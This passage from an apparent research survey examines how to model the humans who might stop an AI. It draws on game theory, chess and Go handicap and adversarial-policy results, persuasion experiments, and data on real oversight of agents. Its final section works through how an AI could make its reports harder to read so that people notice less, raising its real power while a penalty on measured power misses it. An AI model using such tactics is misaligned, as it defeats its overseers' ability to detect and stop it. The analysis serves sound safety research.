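A designer who expects sabotage should accept the slower plan, but one who expects only random mistakes should keep the faster one. Li and Dennis consider a single hostile step and leave longer attacks to future work, so their measure might understate the power of an AI that could interfere repeatedly.

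### Separating skill from goals

An AI can produce poor results for people because it has the wrong goals or because it is bad at achieving its goals. When several AI systems interact, they may also fail to work together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures these problems separately. In its model, each principal hands every decision to one AI agent, and the agents' choices affect each other. Each of the paper's four measures runs from 0 to 1.

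| | One agent and its principal | The agents as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How similar the agent's preferences are to the principal's | How similar the agents' preferences are to each other |
| Capability | How close the agent gets to its best possible result, given what the others do | How well the agents avoid the losses that come from each acting separately |

To calculate an agent's individual capability, take the best and worst results that it could get against the others' current strategies. Then

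individual capability = (actual result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

In the earlier game of matching pennies, the human lost 0.4 per round on average. Her payoff could have been anywhere from −1 to 1, so her individual capability was (−0.4 − (−1))/2 = 0.3.

Skilled individuals can still do badly as a group. For example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces the value to each car by 3 if both take the motorway, and by 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If one took the beach road instead, the average would be 4. An agreement between the cars might achieve this, but better driving by either car would not.

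To see how much each problem matters, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals did better on average as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this difference to how easy it is to coordinate in small games, so the result doesn't show that capability matters less than alignment in large organisations.

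Averages over random games can also hide serious failures. Sourbut and colleagues prove that however small individual errors are, there is a game where perfect play gives everyone their ideal result but play with errors of that size can give everyone nearly their worst. Many games are less fragile, but a tester would need to know which kind the principals are playing before treating small mistakes as harmless.

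Their most useful result for a refusal test is that, in 100 random games, alignment was far easier to estimate from the agents' observed play than capability was. To judge how well an agent did, an observer needs to know what else it could have achieved, and if its skill never changes, the observer may never see a better result. The observer also has to see the agents act both alone and together to separate individual skill from cooperation. The same problem would arise with human principals. If three people always use a stop control as a team, their record doesn't show how well one of them would do if she could not reach the others.

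The simulated principals have preferences but can't act, so they can't refuse anything. Sourbut and colleagues suggest extending the model to let principals act. Without this extension, delegation games can help explain why an AI serves people badly, but they can't measure whether people could stop it.

### Changing how the simulated people choose

Most of these simulations use only one human model, so we have to infer how another model would have changed the results. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) puts AI agents that learn to maximise their expected reward in the same games as simulated humans. The humans follow *cumulative prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and give small probabilities too much weight.

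The AI agents learn from the history of everyone's actions. They try a random action 30% of the time at first, falling to 1% by the end of training. When the values of two actions differ by less than 0.1, both humans and AI agents choose between them partly at random. This design allows a researcher to compare people who fear losses with people who maximise expected reward, without changing the game.

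The stop game shows why this could matter for an AI's power. There, a principal should press if she expects each of the others to press with a probability p above 3/7. Now suppose that losses count double for her, and leave aside any misjudgement of probabilities. Pressing alone then feels like losing 6 instead of 3, while a successful stop is still worth 2, so she presses only if

2 × 2p(1 − p) > 6 × (1 − p)²

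which means that p must be above 3/5. If all three principals think that each of the others is as likely to press as not, they will all press if they weigh gains and losses equally, and the AI's power will be 0. If losses count double, none of them will press, and its power will be 1.

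## Games and experiments with real people

Experiments with real people are slower to run and harder to control than simulations, in which a researcher can double people's fear of loss by changing one number. But experiments can show how large the effects of factors like fear of loss are, at least for the participants. Few involve stopping an AI, so most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as beating a chess program or resisting a leader who exploits people one at a time.

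### Chess without a rook

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program that plays far better than any human. Its developers have adapted it to start games without a knight, a rook or a queen. A perfect opponent would always win from such a position, so if a test assumed idealised opponents, Leela's measured power to win would be 0.

On 29 November 2025, 19 players at a club in Jerusalem faced the chess engine Leela in slow games, with 90 minutes for each player plus 30 seconds per move. Prize money gave them a reason to try hard. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela started 31 of the games without a rook, and of these it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

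Chess ratings let us compare this with ordinary games. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, counting a draw as half a win,

expected score = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−d/400) )

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. The Jerusalem players had an average rating of 2166, and Leela scored 71% against them. A player with a full set of pieces would need a rating of about 2321, the level of a strong master, to do as well. The table also gives Leela's results in blitz, or fast chess, against some of the world's best players, again without a rook.

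| Opponents | Time for each player | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, untitled players | 90 minutes | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Jerusalem, titled players rated 2150 or more | 90 minutes | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes | 39 | 11 | 9 |

The grandmasters scored 25%, slightly less than the Jerusalem players' 29%, although the grandmasters' average rating was almost 550 points higher. The most likely reason is that they had so little time. Leela Chess Zero estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even with Leela in slow games at this handicap, whereas the blitz results suggest that breaking even in blitz would take a rating of about 2900. A human model for a refusal test therefore needs to specify how long the principals have to respond, because someone who can respond competently in an afternoon may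 be unable to do so in three minutes.

The players in the Jerusalem games also had little room for error. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97% on a standard computer measure of accuracy, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. The success rate depends on whether a draw counts, since players won 5 of the 31 games but won or drew 13.

The exact figures are uncertain, partly because most players were young and may have been stronger than their ratings. The organisers also moved first-round winners to a smaller handicap, which removed some of the most successful players from the second round of rook games. Leela won both games it started without a knight, but two games are very weak support for the developers' estimate that a player would need a rating of about 2600 to break even at that handicap.

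Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's matches against Leela at three handicaps. He lost a blitz match 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and another 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. He drew a match of even faster games when it played without a queen. He had expected removing a rook instead of a knight to make more of a difference.

#### How much practice helps

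Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the developers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with three minutes each and one extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost by 25 to 32, and most of the others did much worse.

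Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. If a player makes a serious mistake on one move in fifty, the chance of playing 70 moves without one is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%. Someone who plays nearly every move well can therefore still lose a long game, just as a careful clerk can fail at a thirty-step procedure.

Xiong lost on his first day and credited his later success partly to many fast games against Leela playing without its queen. This suggests that principals could also improve by practising against an AI that resists them, and that their general skill may poorly predict how they would do the first time.

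Beginners can beat Leela if its handicap is large enough. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes winning after several attempts when Leela started without its bishops and knights. Once only a few pieces remained, Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger. Limiting what an AI can do may also allow fairly unskilled people to keep control of it.

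The analysis covers public online games, and its author thinks these games make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing play on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace although they have time to think.

### The program's model of its opponent

Leela's results depend heavily on how it models the people it plays. It chooses a move by searching through possible moves and replies. A standard search focuses increasingly on the opponent's best replies, so the longer it runs, the closer the assumed opponent comes to perfect play. This hurts Leela when it plays without a queen, because every move loses to a perfect opponent, which leaves the search little basis for preferring moves that set traps.

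Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, keeps the imagined opponent fallible. The search treats the opponent's replies normally until it has explored a position a fixed number of times, L. From then on it picks replies at random in the proportions reached so far:

probability of exploring reply a = visits to a when the limit was reached / L

Suppose L is 10 and the search has spent seven visits on a good reply and three on a blunder. It will keep modeling the opponent as blundering 30% of the time, even if further search would have shown that the blunder loses. The search still improves the program's own moves as usual. Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent.

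| Positions searched per move | Games won with standard search | Games won with a fallible imagined opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard search, examining 25 times as many positions reduced the win rate from 35% to 25%. The opponent in these games was not a person, but Joshi says the change also gained Leela's handicap versions about 150 rating points against humans online.

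A refusal test can go wrong in the same way. If testers test an AI against idealised principals, it will look for a strategy that beats those principals. It may find none and give up, and in that case the testers will never see the tricks that would have worked on their own staff.

Leela's developers get their model of people from human games. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* explains that they train the program on 100,000 to 500,000 games against another network that imitates human play, with Leela giving up a piece. Imitation matters because a weak program doesn't fail in the same ways as a weak person. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating in chess, compared programs set to a rating of 1500 with people rated 1500 to 1520. From equally good positions, the programs turned their advantage into points more reliably. The study therefore lowers one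 program-based estimate from 0.71 to 0.63 points per game. A tester who used a weakened AI to stand in for the principals could overestimate them in the same way, even if the AI matched their average skill.

### Go and the value of knowing a weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program called an *adversary* to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could find out how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position but had no access to the network's internal values.

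The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million.

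The adversary that beats KataGo is otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it easily in both of the games on the project's page, *Human games*. Yet KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices. No single competence score can represent all of these results, so a tester needs to know how well the principals do against this particular AI.

People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine ranks one level below the top amateur ranking, according to VICE's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied records of the adversary's games, then played without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on a public Go server at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which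 a top human player would almost never lose to anyone.

Fifteen games are a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the amateur's chance of winning with the trick runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. Without it, an amateur would have almost no chance. Even the world's leading professional, Shin Jinseo, needed a head start in an official 2026 match against KataGo, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Knowing one reliable weakness may therefore help principals facing a far more capable AI more than becoming much more skilled in general.

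People would first have to find the weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years without discovering it, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Training the adversary that found it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo and required querying a copy of KataGo's network.

#### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which a ring was already forming. The original adversary won none of 50 games against one of the resulting versions. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 positions per move.

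*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against adversaries trained to beat it. The table shows results when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (KataGo's version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
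| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

All three of these adversaries still attacked a ring of stones. KataGo's developer explains in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same research, that a fight around such a ring can develop in an enormous number of ways. Once an adversary has found one way that works, it is under little pressure to find others, so a defence against that one may leave many others open.

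The defences made attacks harder, especially for a human. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one new attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo, which was examining only 512 positions per move. He copied another on his third attempt, with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. With a third attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones, he succeeded only when KataGo played without searching ahead.

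Principals who rely on a known weakness to stop an AI should check after every update that they can still exploit it. The Go results also suggest that when one version of a trick stops working, a close variant may still succeed.

#### From the board to a shutdown

Chess and Go exaggerate in some ways how hard an AI would be to stop, because a player can't switch the program off, call in colleagues or use another computer, and the clock limits thinking time. But players can see the whole board, know they are in a contest and have often trained for years, while an operator may not notice a conflict until it is nearly over. We can therefore infer little from the ratings about how skilled an operator would need to be. The games are much better evidence that people can lose from positions where perfect play would guarantee them a win, which a refusal test with idealised principals can lead us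 to overlook.

### Knowing that an AI wrote the message

Pelrine had information about which moves to make. People often get information about AI systems that is much less practical, such as a label on AI-written text. Several governments and companies favour such labels, partly because they hope readers will then think more critically.

In an experiment described in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI wrote the message, to be told that a human policy expert wrote it, or to see no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect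 on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

Other studies have found mixed results. In one covered by the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. A third found that labeling a message as AI-written made very little difference when the AI had tailored it to the reader's personality.

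The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. People can think less of a source and still be persuaded by its arguments, and a refusal test depends on what they would then do. The experiment with 1,601 people is more relevant here because it measured changes in their views directly, though it can't rule out a small effect.

The result doesn't mean that people ignore information. A label identifies an argument's author but not its flaws, so a reader who finds the argument sound may reasonably accept it. But a tester shouldn't assume that principals can resist an AI's arguments just because they know an AI wrote them.

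Even modest persuasion could matter. Suppose all three principals in the example have noticed the problem. If a message from the AI lowered each one's chance of operating the stop control correctly from 0.8 to 0.7, about the same change in percentage points as in the experiment, the AI's power would double from 0.104 to 0.216. We can't assume the effect would be that size. Views on college sport are probably easier to shift than a decision to stop an AI that is disobeying orders, but an AI could keep arguing, whereas the participants read a single message. Conversations with deployed assistants are closer to that kind of repeated persuasion.

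### Resisting a leader together

Economists have run laboratory games with the same basic problem as the stop game. In the game studied in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2006), a leader first decides whether to exploit one or both of two responders. The responders then decide simultaneously whether to challenge the leader, and succeed only if both do. Cason and Mui examined whether non-binding messages can help the responders coordinate.

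The problem is hardest when the leader exploits only one responder and shares the proceeds with the other. In this hypothetical example, both responders start with 8. The leader takes 5 from one, the victim, keeps 4 and gives 1 to the other, the beneficiary. Challenging costs a responder 1, and the leader has to return the money only if both challenge. Each cell lists the victim's payoff first.

| | Beneficiary challenges | Beneficiary stays out |
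|---|---|---|
| Victim challenges | 7, 7 | 2, 9 |
| Victim stays out | 3, 8 | 3, 9 |

The victim should challenge if she thinks the beneficiary will join her with probability above 1/5. But a selfish beneficiary always does better by staying out. Joining a challenge would lower the beneficiary's payoff by 2 and raise the victim's by 5, so she will join only if she cares about the victim's gains at least 2/5 as much as her own. She must also expect the victim to challenge, because challenging alone achieves nothing.

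Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, tested a game of this kind with real people. Joint resistance succeeded 15% of the time when the responders' communication was restricted and 58% of the time when they could write whatever they liked. If we treat these rates as the chance of stopping the leader, free communication cut the leader's power from 0.85 to 0.42.

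The comparison is between two kinds of communication, rather than between communication and silence. It is especially useful for designing a stop procedure because it suggests that a button for signalling "I will resist" may be far less effective than a chat channel. In free conversation, a victim can appeal to the beneficiary's sense of fairness, and each can ask what the other will do.

But the effect of messages depends on who else can read them. In an earlier experiment with the collective resistance game, leaders who could see what the responders wrote used it to choose whom to exploit. Principals who discuss a shutdown on a system that the AI can read could face the same problem.

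### Contracts that depend on buyers' failure to coordinate

Talking helps people resist in Cason and Mui's game, but Landeo and Spier (2009) found in *Naked Exclusion* that it can also hinder resistance. They studied a market in which an established seller tries to keep out a competitor by offering buyers exclusive contracts. The competitor will enter only if enough buyers remain free to deal with it.

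Suppose there are two buyers, and the competitor needs both. If it enters, each buyer saves 10. The seller offers each of them 3 to sign. A buyer who signs is sure to get 3, while one who refuses gets 10 if the other also refuses and nothing if the other signs. As in the stop game, the result depends on what the buyers expect of each other. A buyer should refuse if she thinks the probability that the other will refuse is above 3/10.

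Now suppose the buyers talk and agree to refuse. If the seller has to make both buyers the same offer, it must pay each of them more than 10 to break the agreement. That is more than 20 in total, which isn't worthwhile if keeping the competitor out is worth 15. But if the seller can make different offers, it can pay one buyer 11 and the other nothing. The first buyer will sign regardless of what the second does, the competitor will stay out, and the seller will be 4 better off.

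The experiments followed this pattern. When sellers had to treat buyers alike, communication between the buyers made exclusion less likely and led sellers to make more generous offers. When sellers could discriminate, communication made exclusion more likely, and sellers more often tried to win over one buyer at the other's expense. Letting the modelled principals talk to each other may therefore raise the AI's power rather than lower it, if the AI can respond by giving one of them a reason to stay out.

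Landeo and Spier also found that exclusion was significantly more common when a participant playing the seller chose the offers than when the experimenters fixed the payoffs. A refusal test with fixed incentives could likewise understate the power of an AI that controls budgets, workloads or anything else its principals care about.

When buyers couldn't see each other's offers, the seller found it harder to exclude the competitor profitably. One possible reason is that a buyer who sees a generous offer to another buyer expects that buyer to sign, and so sees no point in holding out.

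Someone outside the group of buyers can help them coordinate. In a follow-up experiment, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) added a fourth participant as the potential competitor. The buyers were more likely to hold out together when this person could communicate with them. A safety officer who can't stop an AI alone might help in a similar way by telling each principal that the others are ready to act.

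#### From the laboratory to a shutdown

Participants in games like these are usually students playing for small sums. They also decide alone, while companies and governments often decide in committees. Cason and Mui tested whether this matters by having groups make every decision in a repeated version of their game. Groups resisted at the same rate as individuals, and leaders exploited others at the same rate too. Communication again helped deter exploitation.

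The stakes are harder to adjust for. Principals facing serious danger might resist more readily than students do over a few dollars, and they might have rehearsed. But the leaders and sellers in these experiments were ordinary participants, and a capable AI might choose its targets and offers much better than they did. Cason and Mui's rates of 15% and 58% are therefore good evidence that free conversation helps people resist, but not good evidence of how often principals would stop an AI.

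## Observations of AI systems in use

The chess players and students in those experiments knew they were in a contest. People who use AI at work or at home usually expect it to cooperate, and decide how closely to watch it. Records of what they do are therefore better evidence of how much attention people normally pay and whether they want to intervene at all. But none of the records below covers a case where all of an AI's principals tried to stop it, so each can inform only part of a human model.

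### How closely people watch an agent

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how people supervise AI *agents*, systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. It analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The most detailed records come from Claude Code, a programming agent. Users approve each of its actions by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

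| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic explains the pattern by saying that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, because someone who checks every step can reject a bad one before Claude takes it and so has less need to interrupt.

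Interruption rates don't measure how many problems people missed. Suppose that every interruption responds to a problem and that 10% of new users' turns go wrong. New users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would then catch half of the problems. If experienced users set harder tasks and 20% of their turns go wrong, they would catch only 45% of the problems by interrupting 9% of turns. Anthropic accepts that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions.

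Most interruptions are not refusals. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. So the interruption rate is weak evidence of how people would respond to an agent that ignored them.

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. If 7% of requests were harmful, a careful user who refused exactly those and a careless user who refused 7% at random would both approve 93%, but the careless user would stop only about one in fourteen harmful requests.

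Humans seem to supervise AI less on complex tasks than on simple ones. Among customers who build their own products on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the records and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. About 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and a user who relies on interrupting the AI may be too late to prevent them.

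On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful in normal work, but evaluators can't rely on them in a refusal test, because an AI that resisted its principals might not stop to ask. The findings may not apply elsewhere, since software is unusually easy to test and all the data come from one company's models.

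### People who hand over their judgement

Even an attentive principal may rely on the AI to tell her what is going on. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They asked whether a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. Claude models screened the conversations and rated the severity of each risk. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

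Anthropic published the approximate rates in its summary of the research.

| Risk to the user | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that aren't her own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against her values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or wrote messages to romantic partners that users seemed to send word for word. Most of these users had asked for such responses and rarely objected to them, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments read messages that researchers had chosen for them.

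These rates are per conversation, not per person. Someone who had 300 conversations a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,300 risk, would have about a 21% chance of at least one severe case of the first kind that year. But the risk is higher for people in distress and for certain topics, so the share of users affected could be much smaller, with some of them affected repeatedly.

The ratings measure potential harm, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken actions that didn't reflect their values, often with regret. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so.

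In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

This is relevant to vigilance, Carey and Everitt's condition that people ask for shutdown when they should. Complaints may alert a developer to advice that people regret, but users who don't know an AI has misled them have no reason to complain. But the ratings don't prove that users prefer harmful answers, because we don't know how the same users would have rated better ones.

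These rates shouldn't be applied to people who supervise AI at work, because about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software. The study also measured what happened to people rather than what they could do. A user who lets Claude write a difficult message may still be able to write one herself, so her reliance doesn't show that Claude could stop her from taking back control.

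### Users who wanted a model back

A refusal test assumes that the principals want to stop the AI, but many ChatGPT users wanted to keep the model GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed the menu that let people choose older models. Users protested, and about 72 hours later chief executive Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o would return, Gizmodo reported. It was back by 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Altman also promised paying users plenty of notice before any further withdrawal, VentureBeat reported.

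OpenAI (2026) recalls that some paying subscribers objected because they wanted more time to move their work to another model. Other users were attached to GPT-4o itself. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by someone who credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. Users protested again when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of messages about the model arrived in the chat during a live interview with Altman.

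The case is good evidence that people can organise quickly without a formal procedure, and that a developer may reverse a withdrawal under pressure from its customers. It also shows why a tester should decide how long a stop has to last to count as successful. The withdrawal would have counted in a test that ended on 8 August, but the developer had reversed it by 13 August.

OpenAI had the technical means to withdraw GPT-4o, used them, and then changed its mind, so the episode is not evidence that the model could resist shutdown. The reversal reflected disagreement among the model's principals rather than a failure to coordinate. OpenAI was also replacing an old product rather than responding to a danger, and some of the users who objected might have accepted the withdrawal if the company had told them that GPT-4o was unsafe.

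### Developers who would not pause alone

Developers can have the opposite problem, where several want to slow down but none wants to do it alone. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

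Anthropic mainly argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

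Keeping such a promise may still be reasonable, because in the version of the stop game where principals decide in turn, one person who presses early can lead the others to press too. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, which gives this some support. But a company gives up much less by writing a framework than by pausing, so we can't infer that they would have paused if Anthropic had.

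Whether promises could help depends on what the developers want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a game in which each player does better by carrying on, even if everyone else stops. In the stop game, by contrast, a player is willing to stop if enough others will. Anthropic has adopted some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its relevant competitors are keeping to the same standards, which fits the stop game better. However, a developer that meant to carry on regardless could make the same offer, because it would give up nothing until the others accepted.

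Axios reported that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access to their systems and agree on limits to the pace of development. According to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*, Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed him, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said a slowdown would not happen.

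On Lovett and Pettit's account, a group must share a plan and know that its members want the same thing. The September statements partly met both conditions, but each developer also has to trust the others to act. Suppose a pause works only if five developers join, and one of them thinks each of the other four has an independent 80% chance of joining. That developer would then put the chance of all four joining at only 41%.

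Anthropic gave up a safety commitment and blamed a lack of coordination. Its decision is only indirect evidence about a refusal test, because the company was deciding whether to build more capable models, not trying to stop a model that was resisting it. Each developer would also have a stronger reason to act in an emergency that threatened them all.

### Whether to hand over decisions

Some principals might also give up control deliberately. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute over this in November. According to Yeni Şafak's account of the article, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources said some Anthropic employees agree that people will, and should, safely hand some authority to superintelligent AI. Critics feared that this would gradually erode human free will. Meta's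 AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said that losing all control over the future would be a terrible trade for curing cancer.

Anthropic disputed the report, and Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also distinguished governing society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). He accused some rivals of insisting that AI should be just a tool while building products no different from anyone else's.

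The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports the Anthropic chief's denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become leaders and give orders to people. In February 2026 he said that people would want to hand matters over to AI when lives or safety are at stake. Neither remark clearly contradicts his denial, because the first is a prediction rather than a recommendation and the second could refer to specific tasks.

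It is harder to tell whether people who hand over enough tasks would eventually hand over control too. The Straits Times also reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Anthropic's staff can still decide what to build, but if they lost the ability to work without Claude, they would lose much more by refusing its help. A refusal test would measure whether people could take back decisions they had handed over, and none of the statements in the dispute is evidence of that.

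### Losing influence without a power-seeking AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seeking power. All three serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because all three need human work. Labour receives about 60% of national income in the United States. If AI replaced most workers, companies would have less reason to keep people satisfied, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent them. Organisations that insisted on human involvement would lose out to competitors that did not.

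Refusal would be weaker if people did less of the work, even if the principals were idealised. A strike by people who do 60% of a company's work would halt most of it. If they did only 5%, most of the work would continue, however skilled, informed and united they were. They might still be able to switch the AI off, but they would then lose nearly everything the company produced.

People might notice that they are losing influence and organise to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area would make it harder to resist losing it in others. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers with AI could spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.

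The records support parts of this argument. Anthropic cited competition as a reason to drop a restraint when it changed its policy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on AI could outcompete those who don't, even if the work they produce together no longer reflects their values. But the petition and the GPT-4o protests show that people sometimes notice changes in AI and organise in response. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt more often than less experienced ones.

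Testing the whole argument would require following institutions for years, perhaps using the coalition measures discussed in the RAND interview. The user ratings in the disempowerment study cover only about one year. The share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over that time, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people were becoming more dependent on AI or different people were leaving ratings.

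## How a strategic AI could exploit the gap between modelled and real people

People can become less attentive, or less able to work without AI, even if no system is trying to cause this. But an AI that benefits from their inattention may have a reason to cause it. If designers penalise an AI for gaining measured power, its best strategy is to gain real power in ways that don't change the measurement. Most of the evidence for this is theoretical, though in some experiments language models learned to exploit simulated users.

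### A loss of control that the penalty misses

In the example of the three principals, each notices that the AI is still working with probability 0.6 and then operates the stop control correctly with probability 0.8. If they don't warn each other, the AI finishes its project with probability 0.530. Now suppose the AI makes its reports harder to read, and each principal's chance of noticing falls to 0.3. Each then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so

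real power = 0.76³ + 3 × 0.24 × 0.76² = 0.855

Designers might try to prevent this by penalizing the AI for any increase in its measured power. The size of the penalty depends on how they model people.

| Assumption about the principals | Measured power before | Measured power after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, competent and coordinated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpless | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Notice with probability 0.6 whatever the AI does | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0 |
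| Notice as often as the real principals do | 0.530 | 0.855 | 0.325 |

Assuming perfect principals and assuming helpless ones are opposite mistakes, but under either assumption the AI's measured power cannot rise here. The error is harder to find in the model that fixes noticing at 0.6. That model is exactly right until the AI acts, so a tester who checked it against the real principals beforehand would find nothing wrong. To register what changes once the AI acts, a model has to include the AI's effect on people.

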